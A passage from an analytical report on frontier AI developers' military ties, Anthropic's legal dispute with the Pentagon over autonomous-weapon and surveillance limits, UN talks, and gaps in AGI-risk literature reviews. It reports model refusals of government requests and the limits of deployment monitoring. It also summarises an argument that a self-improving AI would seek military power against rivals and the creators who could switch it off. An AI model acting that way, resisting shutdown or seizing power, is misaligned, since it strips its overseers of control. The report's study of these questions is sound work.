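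American law also restricts AI from DeepSeek and its backer, High-Flyer, in Pentagon contracts, as GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* records. The restriction shows that Congress distrusts DeepSeek, but it isn't evidence that the company works for the Chinese military, because fear of leaked data would be reason enough to impose it.

All five Chinese companies are therefore "unspecified". Fitzgerald and colleagues coded one Chinese research centre as "yes" because of a single paper written with a military academy. By the same standard, a thorough search of Chinese-language papers and procurement notices could well change the coding of some of the five to "yes".

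| Developer | Code | Military connection | Closest documented rung | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Contract worth up to $200 million; classified networks; ChatGPT in Maven | Targeting support, exact use undisclosed | July 2025 to September 2026 | CDAO; The Intercept; Vincent |
| Anthropic | Yes | Contract worth up to $200 million; Claude in Maven until 2026 | Targeting support, from press reports | July 2025 to September 2026 | CDAO; The Intercept; Vincent |
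| Google | Yes | Contract worth up to $200 million; agreement for classified networks | Intelligence analysis, as a contract aim | July 2025 to May 2026 | CDAO; The Intercept; Los Angeles Times |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Contract worth up to $200 million; classified networks; Grok in Maven | Targeting support, exact use undisclosed | July 2025 to September 2026 | CDAO; Los Angeles Times; Vincent |
| Microsoft | Yes | Agreement for classified networks, after years of classified work | Unclear | May 2026 | Los Angeles Times; Newsmax |
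| Amazon | Yes | Agreement for classified networks, after years of classified work | Unclear | May 2026 | Los Angeles Times; Newsmax |
| Meta | Yes | Llama open to US defence agencies and contractors; defence contracts | Unclear | November 2024 to July 2026 | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) |
| Mistral | Yes | Framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry | Unclear | January 2026 | French armed forces ministry |
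| Zhipu | Unspecified | Alleged help with military modernisation; disputed | Unclear | January 2025 | US Commerce Department |
| Tencent | Unspecified | On the Pentagon's list of military companies; disputed | Unclear | January 2025 | Pentagon list |
| DeepSeek | Unspecified | Alleged support for military and intelligence operations; second-hand | Unclear | June 2025 | Unnamed US official, through Reuters |
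| Alibaba | Unspecified | Alleged help against American targets; second-hand and disputed | Unclear | November 2025 | White House memo, through the Financial Times |
| Baidu | Unspecified | Military researchers' use of Ernie; Baidu denies any affiliation | Unclear | January 2024 | South China Morning Post |

The surveys also counted past connections, such as the Navy's funding of LIDA's predecessor, so Anthropic remains a "yes" for military connections even though the Pentagon has nearly finished removing its models. Adding Nvidia, whose classified agreement covers its own Nemotron models, would make the list longer.

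### Is any military now pursuing AGI for strategic purposes?

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, on the public record, no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Since then, the American government has begun to plan explicitly for AGI. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it.

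The committee's job is to plan for AGI rather than build it. It must draw up policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, examine whether commanders could still override such systems, and assess any efforts by adversaries to develop AGI. A report to Congress, with a public version, is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee's mandate ends in December 2027. Lawfare, a site on national security law, points out that the law does not define AGI. An earlier bill, introduced in the US Congress in July 2025, would have named the committee the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee".

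It is unclear whether the committee has done anything. The law gives Stanley's office a seat on it, but his written statement from six weeks after the deadline mentions neither the committee nor AGI. Most of the statement is about getting existing AI to more people faster.

It does include one plan that resembles an AGI developer's work. The department intends to build national computing centres of at least 100 megawatts each to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. If the Pentagon trained one on that scale, it would be a developer as well as a customer. But Stanley also told Congress that the department should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it, and he did not present the centres as an AGI project.

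*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed in June 2026 that the Pentagon study the value of creating a secure, department-led project to develop AGI. This is indirect evidence that no such project was publicly known, because Harrigan, a congressman, would have had little reason to ask for the study if he knew of a project already under way. However, he might not have known about a secret programme, or might not have been free to reveal it.

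The Super Intelligence Force is much weaker evidence of military connections than its name suggests. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it is a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, and Emil Michael sits on it beside officials responsible for consumer protection and the civil service. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and it will not be a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains.

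On 13 November the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following an executive order Trump had signed five days earlier that required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The office's programmes did not change. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) cites Marine Corps guidance that the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. Anyone who repeats the GCRI surveys will have to allow for this, since a keyword search for military interest in superintelligence will now turn up chatbots and logistics software.

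In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and preventing its risks. The statement came from a meeting on the economy and gave the technology no military role. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, a less ambitious goal. Chinese military writing treats AI as a whole, rather than AGI in particular, as central to future wars. Congress has told the Pentagon's committee to look into "any pursuit" of AGI by adversaries, which leaves open whether any adversary is pursuing it.

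The 2020 conclusion is therefore only partly true now. There is still no public evidence of a military running its own project to build AGI, but this no longer implies that armed forces have no strategic interest in what AGI developers produce. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that when Stanley's office took its new name, he described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain". Allowing for the rhetoric, that is the kind of strategic aim that worried Shulman in 2009, and the Pentagon is pursuing it with models from companies that want to build AGI.

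### Who the developers are and how close they come to weapons

In 2020, the typical AGI project with a military connection was a small university group with a research grant, but by 2026 it was a large company selling a finished product to the military and other customers.

AGI developers also depend less on military money than they used to. A university group could have trouble continuing without its grant, whereas frontier developers raised over $120 billion in 2025, by Stanley's figure. The four July 2025 contracts come to less than 1% of that, even if the Pentagon spends the full amount. The military now needs the companies' models more than the companies need its money, which helps explain why Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

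Developers' military ties have moved from basic research and occasional intelligence analysis to targeting support. There is evidence that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have worked inside a system that helps people choose and strike targets. For the other five "yes" developers, the public evidence either shows only work further removed from targeting or does not show what the work is.

No public source describes one of these companies' general-purpose models selecting and engaging targets by itself. Weapons that do this already exist, but they use narrower software. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones, whose machine-learning software ran on Nvidia chips. The Pentagon is also developing drone swarms through a project named Swarm Forge. Stanley described it as semi-autonomous but did not say whose models, if any, it uses.

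## Are the developers' models allowed in autonomous weapons?

American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass a review, and it has no special rule against weapons that run on a language model. Anthropic's terms prohibit them. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that every contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", and it cut Anthropic off when the company refused. Since then one court has ruled for Anthropic and another against it, but neither decided whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

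### What the Pentagon requires before fielding an autonomous weapon

No American law forbids autonomous weapons as a class. The main constraint is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy quoted earlier for its definitions. The 2023 text sets out a series of conditions:

1. Before formal development starts, three senior officials review the design. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
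2. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon has to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
3. The armed forces write procedures and train operators, who need controls they can understand and a clear way to turn the weapon's functions on and off.
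4. Before fielding, senior officials review the weapon again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The weapon also needs another legal review.
5. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

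The directive does not define the "appropriate" level of human judgement, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who decides when and where to release a weapon may comply even if the weapon then picks its own targets. A language model would have to pass the same tests as any other software, which would be hard for a system whose answers are difficult to predict. A contractor who replaced one model with another might also need a new review, since the algorithm would have changed.

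The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. A developer that relies on it to keep its model out of an unsafe weapon therefore depends on rules its customer can change. President Trump's June memorandum gave the department until early September 2026 to update the directive, and it is unclear whether the department has done so.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

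The lawsuits put much of the negotiation on the public record. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

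In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael's post gives him a seat on the first of the directive's review panels.

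In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, telling the department to include the words "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of sensitive government systems, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

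These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic is a danger and the other that it is indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that he had no legal authority for that wider ban.

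The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description, two days earlier, of a hostile company that posed an unacceptable threat.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He said Anthropic based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. Language models can produce answers their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when a model acts with little supervision. If Claude misidentifies a vehicle in a photograph for an analyst, the analyst has a chance to notice the mistake, but that chance is lost if a weapon acts on the answer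 automatically.

Anthropic's reliability objection to autonomous weapons concerns current models, so better test results could in principle overturn it. Its objection to surveillance is different: it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate. The company also said that giving up either limit would contradict its values, which suggests that reliability was not its only reason. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei had discussed the need for firm limits on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Perfect reliability would not remove that concern, because whoever controlled the weapons could still use them as they wished.

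The Pentagon also tests the models, which weakens the reliability argument. Its staff and the cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude before use, and Directive 3000.09 requires much more testing before a weapon enters service. If those tests work, they should catch an unreliable model without a contractual ban. Anthropic's position makes most sense if the tests might miss rare failures, or if the Pentagon might weaken or waive them under pressure.

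### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the law, rather than a supplier's terms of service, should determine how the armed forces fight. Amodei partly agreed, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed over whether a company can sell a product while excluding some lawful uses.

Companies routinely exclude uses of their products, but the military has practical reasons to worry. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing incoming missiles may not have time to call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. But even if the company offered exceptions in order to be flexible, an officer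 could not be sure that permission would arrive.

Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive raised it with a software supplier, and the record does not show whether the concern was ethical or technical. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Trust in the model itself is also an issue, because a customer cannot fully inspect how a language model reaches its answers, and the company that trains it shapes what it will refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank, and Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He accepted that a company may criticise the government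 and decline its business.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do, but weaker reasons to treat the company as a potential saboteur. The Pentagon could have ended the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

Michael has since described the dispute more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on a partisan site, quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description does not match the court record, in which only two limits remained in dispute. He may have meant the stricter terms that apply to Anthropic's commercial customers, including defence contractors.

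### What Anthropic could see and control

Michael warned in his original memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a war. The evidence in the California case contradicts this. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy running on the Pentagon's systems. To change the model, the company has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon tests it and decides whether to install it. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

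The same evidence shows that Anthropic could do little to enforce its own limits. Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to behave safely, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and makes customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software scores prompts for risk but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The usage policy is only a contract. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might never have found out.

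The limit therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word and on any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model. It was much weaker than the operational veto Hegseth described, though it could still restrain a department that wanted to avoid breaching its contracts.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Lin, in California, struck down the first designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that it covers covert attacks, not a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. By then the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

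In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

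On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the department considered authorised and necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic later resolved them.

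Much of the disagreement is about the wording of the two laws. The second covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control. On that reading, Anthropic's motives do not matter. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes Anthropic's petition of 13 October asking the court to reconsider. The company argued that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors until it could cover every government contractor. The objection has some force, because every developer trains its own models and decides what they refuse.

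The designation remains in force for now. On 18 November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Both sides cite the unpredictability of language models. Anthropic says it makes Claude unfit for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon and two appeals judges treated it as a reason to distrust the supplier. If the judges are right that nobody can be sure what such a model will do, that is also a reason to keep any developer's model out of autonomous weapons. The case did not require the judges to consider this.

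### Has the Pentagon stopped using Claude?

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell at the start of September. On 10 September, with most of the classified work moved, Michael said he expected to finish by the end of the month. When CNBC asked him in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities", for supply-chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses.

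One possible exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Lin's order mentions news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Civilian agencies have also returned to the company. Business Today reported that Anthropic announced a deal on 27 October that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude. The government has largely kept using the technology but removed it from the work where the two limits might have mattered.

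### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Less is publicly known about the terms of Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, had accepted "lawful operational use" by the May announcement on classified networks.

A contract on those terms can still mention autonomous weapons. But unless the Pentagon makes an exception to its own January memorandum, a clause about them can exclude only uses that law or policy already forbids. Neither forbids autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon can probably use a model from any of these companies in one that has passed the directive's reviews. This is an inference from the Pentagon's general terms, and individual contracts may add to them.

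By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's lawyers and reviewers would normally decide whether a use complies. A company might object, but only if it knew about the use. OpenAI may be better placed to find out than Anthropic was, because its engineers can work inside the military, but the public text of its contract does not show how much they may see or whether they may report it to the company. OpenAI and the Pentagon had also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was criticising a direct competitor hours after Anthropic lost its contract.

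The Pentagon's request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" matters because refusals are the one safeguard that works inside the model, without anyone at the company having to see the prompt or enforce the contract. If OpenAI supplied a model that almost never refused, it would lose that safeguard on networks where its other safeguards may already be weak.

There are also ordinary reasons for the request. Commercial models often refuse questions about explosives or pathogens, which are routine subjects for an army. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange a version suited to the agency's work. The phrase alone doesn't show that the Pentagon wanted a model that would fire weapons.

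OpenAI denies that it agreed to the clause, and the documents do not settle whether it did. The clause appears in a contract version labelled P00003. Biddle reports that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version with the same label. None of the released documents is marked "draft". OpenAI's denial would fit the evidence if two different texts had the same label. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, blamed "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released documents and the signed contract.

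### How close the models have come to firing weapons

The best-documented military uses are in intelligence and targeting support. The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and says humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News. Claude reportedly helped identify targets in that war. This may have been within Anthropic's terms, because the restriction was on fully autonomous weapons and a person was still supposed to choose what to strike.

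How much that person contributes is harder to establish. An officer is "in the loop" whether they study a proposed target for an hour or approve it in five seconds, and the directive sets no minimum time for a decision. Faster targeting could therefore bring a model close to selecting targets itself while the weapon was still classed as semi-autonomous.

There is less evidence on drones. Stanley's account of the Swarm Forge project does not make clear whether a general-purpose model directs the drones, and even a successful test would not show that the Pentagon had approved such a system for combat. A model could also turn a spoken order into a flight plan without helping to choose targets, so readers can infer little from the term "AI-directed drone" about who decides to fire.

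No public source shows any of these models firing a weapon by itself. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" shows that it wants to keep the option. But it objected to suppliers setting any limits, so it might have been just as opposed to a limit on a use it had no plans for.

### The United Nations talks

International law could take the decision away from both the Pentagon and the companies, but no treaty does so yet. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

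Campaigners wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol and finish them within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, said that years of expert talks had already identified what a treaty should contain. It blamed the long stalemate largely on states that had exploited the convention's consensus rule, which lets a single government block a decision. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

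The conference agreed to less than that. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. It could still be a binding protocol or a voluntary text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

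The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a vote. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover most designs in which a current language model chooses targets, and it would bind the militaries of the states that joined, whichever developer supplied them. If the experts use their full two years, then until at least late 2028 the limits on American models will come from the Pentagon's directive and whatever terms its suppliers can still negotiate.

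## What did the systematic review of AGI risk find on defence?

McLean and colleagues found 16 articles on the risks of AGI, and none dealt with defence or autonomous weapons. The gap could be due to secrecy or a lack of interest in risk, but also to the review's search rules, which would have missed most published work on military AI.

### How the review searched

On 26 August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, McLean and colleagues searched three academic databases: Scopus, Web of Science and that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists. Their article appeared online in August 2021 and in a journal issue in 2023, so later works often date it to 2023.

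An article had to contain at least one term for AGI and at least one for risk. The AGI terms were "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence", "strong AI", "technological singularity" and "technological explosion". The risk terms included "safety", "danger", "threat", "accident", "security" and "value". The researchers then narrowed the results in stages:

1. The databases returned 136 records: 61 from Scopus, 58 from Web of Science and 17 from the ACM.
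2. Removing 39 duplicates left 97.
3. The researchers read the titles and abstracts of the 97 and rejected 80, leaving 17.
4. They read those 17 in full and rejected six, leaving 11.
5. They checked the bibliographies of the eligible articles, found 18 more candidates and accepted five, for a total of 16.

Almost a third of the final set came from bibliographies, which suggests that the search terms missed a good deal of relevant work. The search term "technological explosion" looks like a slip, because the usual name for an AI rapidly improving itself is "intelligence explosion", the phrase used in the review's introduction. The researchers also noticed that the articles they accepted used many other names for AGI that the search had left out, such as "superintelligent AI" and "high-level machine intelligence".

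### What the 16 articles covered

Eight of the articles were philosophical discussions, on subjects such as how to confine an AGI or give it morals. Five used models, including one that treated the race to build AGI as a contest in which every competitor spends resources but only the winner gets the prize. Two assessed existing rules, one examining the international standard for risk management and the other the legal powers of the United Nations. The last was a survey of university students in Taiwan.

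Only three articles described what the AGI would do. The Taiwanese survey asked about 12 occupations, self-driving vehicles and smart homes. Another article considered a malicious AI, and a third looked at manufacturing, communication and technology. McLean and colleagues considered the lack of description in the other articles a significant limitation, because most risk assessment methods need a description of the system's tasks and goals. The problem would be acute in defence, where an AGI that plans supply convoys and one that aims missiles could fail in very different ways.

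The researchers listed the domains covered as autonomous vehicles, human professions, smart homes, manufacturing, communication, energy, law, and the environment and society. They singled out healthcare as missing, along with defence and autonomous weapons. Healthcare was not completely absent, since surgeons were one of the 12 occupations in the Taiwanese survey. The article on the United Nations seems to have come closest to defence. It proposed an international agency to enforce rules on AI development, with the use of force as a last resort, which is a different subject from the use of AI by armed forces.

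The review also sorted the risks into six categories: an AGI escaping its owners' control, unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor ethics, inadequate management, and threats to humanity's existence. Several of these could involve weapons, but none is specifically about them.

### The two explanations

McLean and colleagues counted nine projects with military connections among the 45 in the 2017 survey, but their own search found no military research. They suggested that such research may be confidential and unpublished, or that it may not focus specifically on risk.

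There was little reason to assume, as the argument does, that projects with military connections would normally produce risk studies for such a search to find. Most of the nine had grants for basic research on models of the mind, and the review notes that most projects in the 2017 survey, including civilian ones, had no identifiable engagement with safety.

The set of articles is also small. The review's own table labels nine of the 16 as general, or not about any particular domain, which leaves seven to cover everything else. The list of domains also omits policing and farming, and secrecy is an unlikely explanation for the absence of farming. If one in 20 articles on AGI risk dealt with defence, a random draw of 16 would contain none of them 44% of the time (0.95^16). Even if the share were one in ten, the chance would be 19%. The review was meant to collect every eligible article rather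 than a random sample, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that a gap of this kind can easily arise in such a small field without any special cause.

The two explanations also leave out other possibilities. Researchers might have published the work outside the sources the review covered, or described it in different words, or nobody might have done it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, gives some evidence for the last possibility. It says that strategists and military experts could until recently laugh at people who predicted very advanced AI. This is one writer's impression, but if it is right, military scholars may have avoided the subject because it was not respectable.

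### What the rules on format removed

The review excluded conference papers, books, grey literature, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), other reviews, editorials and anything not in English. The researchers set these limits because they wanted to find out how much of the fast-growing writing on AGI risk had become formal scientific study. They also worried that policymakers, who often rely on peer-reviewed evidence, would not take the risks seriously without it.

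The review by McLean and colleagues covered only peer-reviewed journal articles, which excluded most of the field's work. They cite Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's broad 2015 survey of writing on catastrophic AGI risk. Fewer than a third of its 314 sources were peer-reviewed journal articles, and many of those were not directly about AI. Near the end of their article, McLean and colleagues acknowledged that the excluded formats might contain relevant work and that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences, but they did not apply this caveat to the missing defence research.

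One work that the review left out was about exactly this subject. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, argued that almost any sufficiently ambitious AI would try to gain military power. A convergent goal is one that helps an AI achieve almost any other goal, as money does for people. The argument runs as follows:

- An AI whose goals cover the whole world will come into conflict with others who want something different. They include its creators, who could switch it off, as well as nation states, teams building other AIs, and any rival AIs that already exist.
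- To prevail, the AI needs ways to "kill the opponent or change his will without negotiations", which is how the chapter defines the instruments of militarisation. These could include hacking as well as conventional weapons.
- This applies even if the AI is benevolent, because it would still have to protect people from other AIs.
- National defence and the AI's own need for power would eventually merge. An AI project run with a military would have an early advantage, but a superintelligence created in that environment would have distorted values.

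The argument is speculative, since it depends on the AI having goals without limits in space or time, and the chapter offers historical analogies rather than tests. If the review had included the chapter, it would have been one more philosophical discussion, but it is clearly a published study of the risks of military AGI.

The review excluded it because it is a chapter in an edited book, although the review's reference list also gives one of the 16 accepted articles, by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, as a book chapter. Even if the review had allowed book chapters, it might not have included this one, because the abstract refers to "superintelligence" and "military AI" but contains none of the review's five AGI terms.

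Turchin and Denkenberger also point to two substantial reports from 2017. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies published one on AI and the future of defence, which described AI spreading from drones into strategic planning. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the other, on AI and national security, for IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research body. It touched on global catastrophic risks. The review could not have included either report because both were grey literature.

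These examples show that the review missed some work, but they don't show that it missed a large amount. Turchin and Denkenberger, who could cite work in any format, still called the militarisation of early self-improving AI "underexplored". They blamed the field's assumption that the first superintelligence would be so much stronger than any rival that it could win without anything like a war. If they are right, AGI researchers neglected military questions partly because of their own theories.

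### Research on autonomous weapons that never mentions AGI

The review's search terms probably excluded more defence research than its limits on publication format did. A journal article on whether an armed drone can tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a spade might discuss accidents, security and civilian deaths, but its author would have no reason to write "artificial general intelligence" or "technological singularity", so the search would not return it.

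If McLean and colleagues had found the article in a bibliography, they would have had to reject it anyway, because their rules excluded work solely on ordinary or narrow AI. That rule was reasonable for a review of AGI. But no autonomous weapon in service in 2020 ran on AGI, so the review's statement that research on "defence and autonomous weapons systems" did not feature is accurate but easy to misread. It means that none of the 16 articles examined AGI in such weapons, not that there was little research on the weapons themselves.

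The review was also restricted to English, so a study of the dangers of military AI written in Chinese or Russian would have been ineligible even if it had appeared in a leading journal and used translations of every search term.

### How often later work mentions weapons

The broadest later evidence comes from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The database collects published lists and classifications of AI risks and sorts their contents into 24 subdomains. The March 2026 version covers 74 documents and 1,725 risks. Only 25 of the documents are peer-reviewed articles, and the rest are preprints, conference papers and reports, so a review limited to journals can miss much of this literature.

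One of the 24 subdomains is "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". It is among the most widely mentioned, but it takes up little of the database:

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
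| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% | 7% |
| Competitive dynamics, including arms races | 21% | 1% |
| Risks from several AIs interacting | 7% | 3% |

A document that mentions the weapons category has roughly two entries in it, while the average document has about 23 entries in total. This coverage is brief, but not unusually so. An even spread of risks over the 24 subdomains would give each about 4%, and weapons get slightly more than that.

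The figures overstate the attention to military weapons in one way, because the category also covers malicious software and terrorists making biological weapons, so a document can count towards the 60% without mentioning armed forces. The figures may also understate that attention, because Slattery and colleagues put each risk into only one subdomain. They place the category under malicious use and treat autonomous weapons mostly as a matter of deliberate human decisions, though they recognise that such weapons can also malfunction or escape control. A weapon that fires at the wrong target because of poor software might therefore appear under "lack of capability or robustness". An AI that hacks into military hardware and takes over its weapons belongs under dangerous capabilities.

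The repository measures how often general lists of AI risks include weapons, and most of them do. It cannot show how much specialist research exists, either, because Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications and excluded documents about a single sector or a single category of risk. A detailed catalogue of military AI risks would therefore have been ineligible.

Slattery and colleagues recorded nothing in the weapons category for the reviews that deal specifically with AGI, which are the 2021 review and a 2018 review of AGI safety research by Tom Everitt and others. Some later accounts also fail to mention the lack of defence research. The repository's web summary of McLean and colleagues lists the shortage of peer-reviewed articles and risk models among the limitations of the literature, but leaves out defence.

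*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a more recent review, had broader inclusion criteria. It included "artificial general intelligence" among its search terms and accepted reports, dissertations, books, conference papers and working papers as well as journal articles. Slattery and colleagues record it as covering the weapons category. This is consistent with the idea that the 2021 result depended partly on where the researchers looked. However, the newer review also searched for all kinds of AI, concentrated on large-scale harm and drew on several more years of publications, any of which could explain the difference.

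The gap had begun to close by then. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) examines a hypothetical combat drone system run by an AGI, and all six of the 2021 review's authors worked on it. It appeared in conference proceedings, which the review excluded, so anyone repeating the review today under the same rules would miss it.

### What "scarce" can fairly mean

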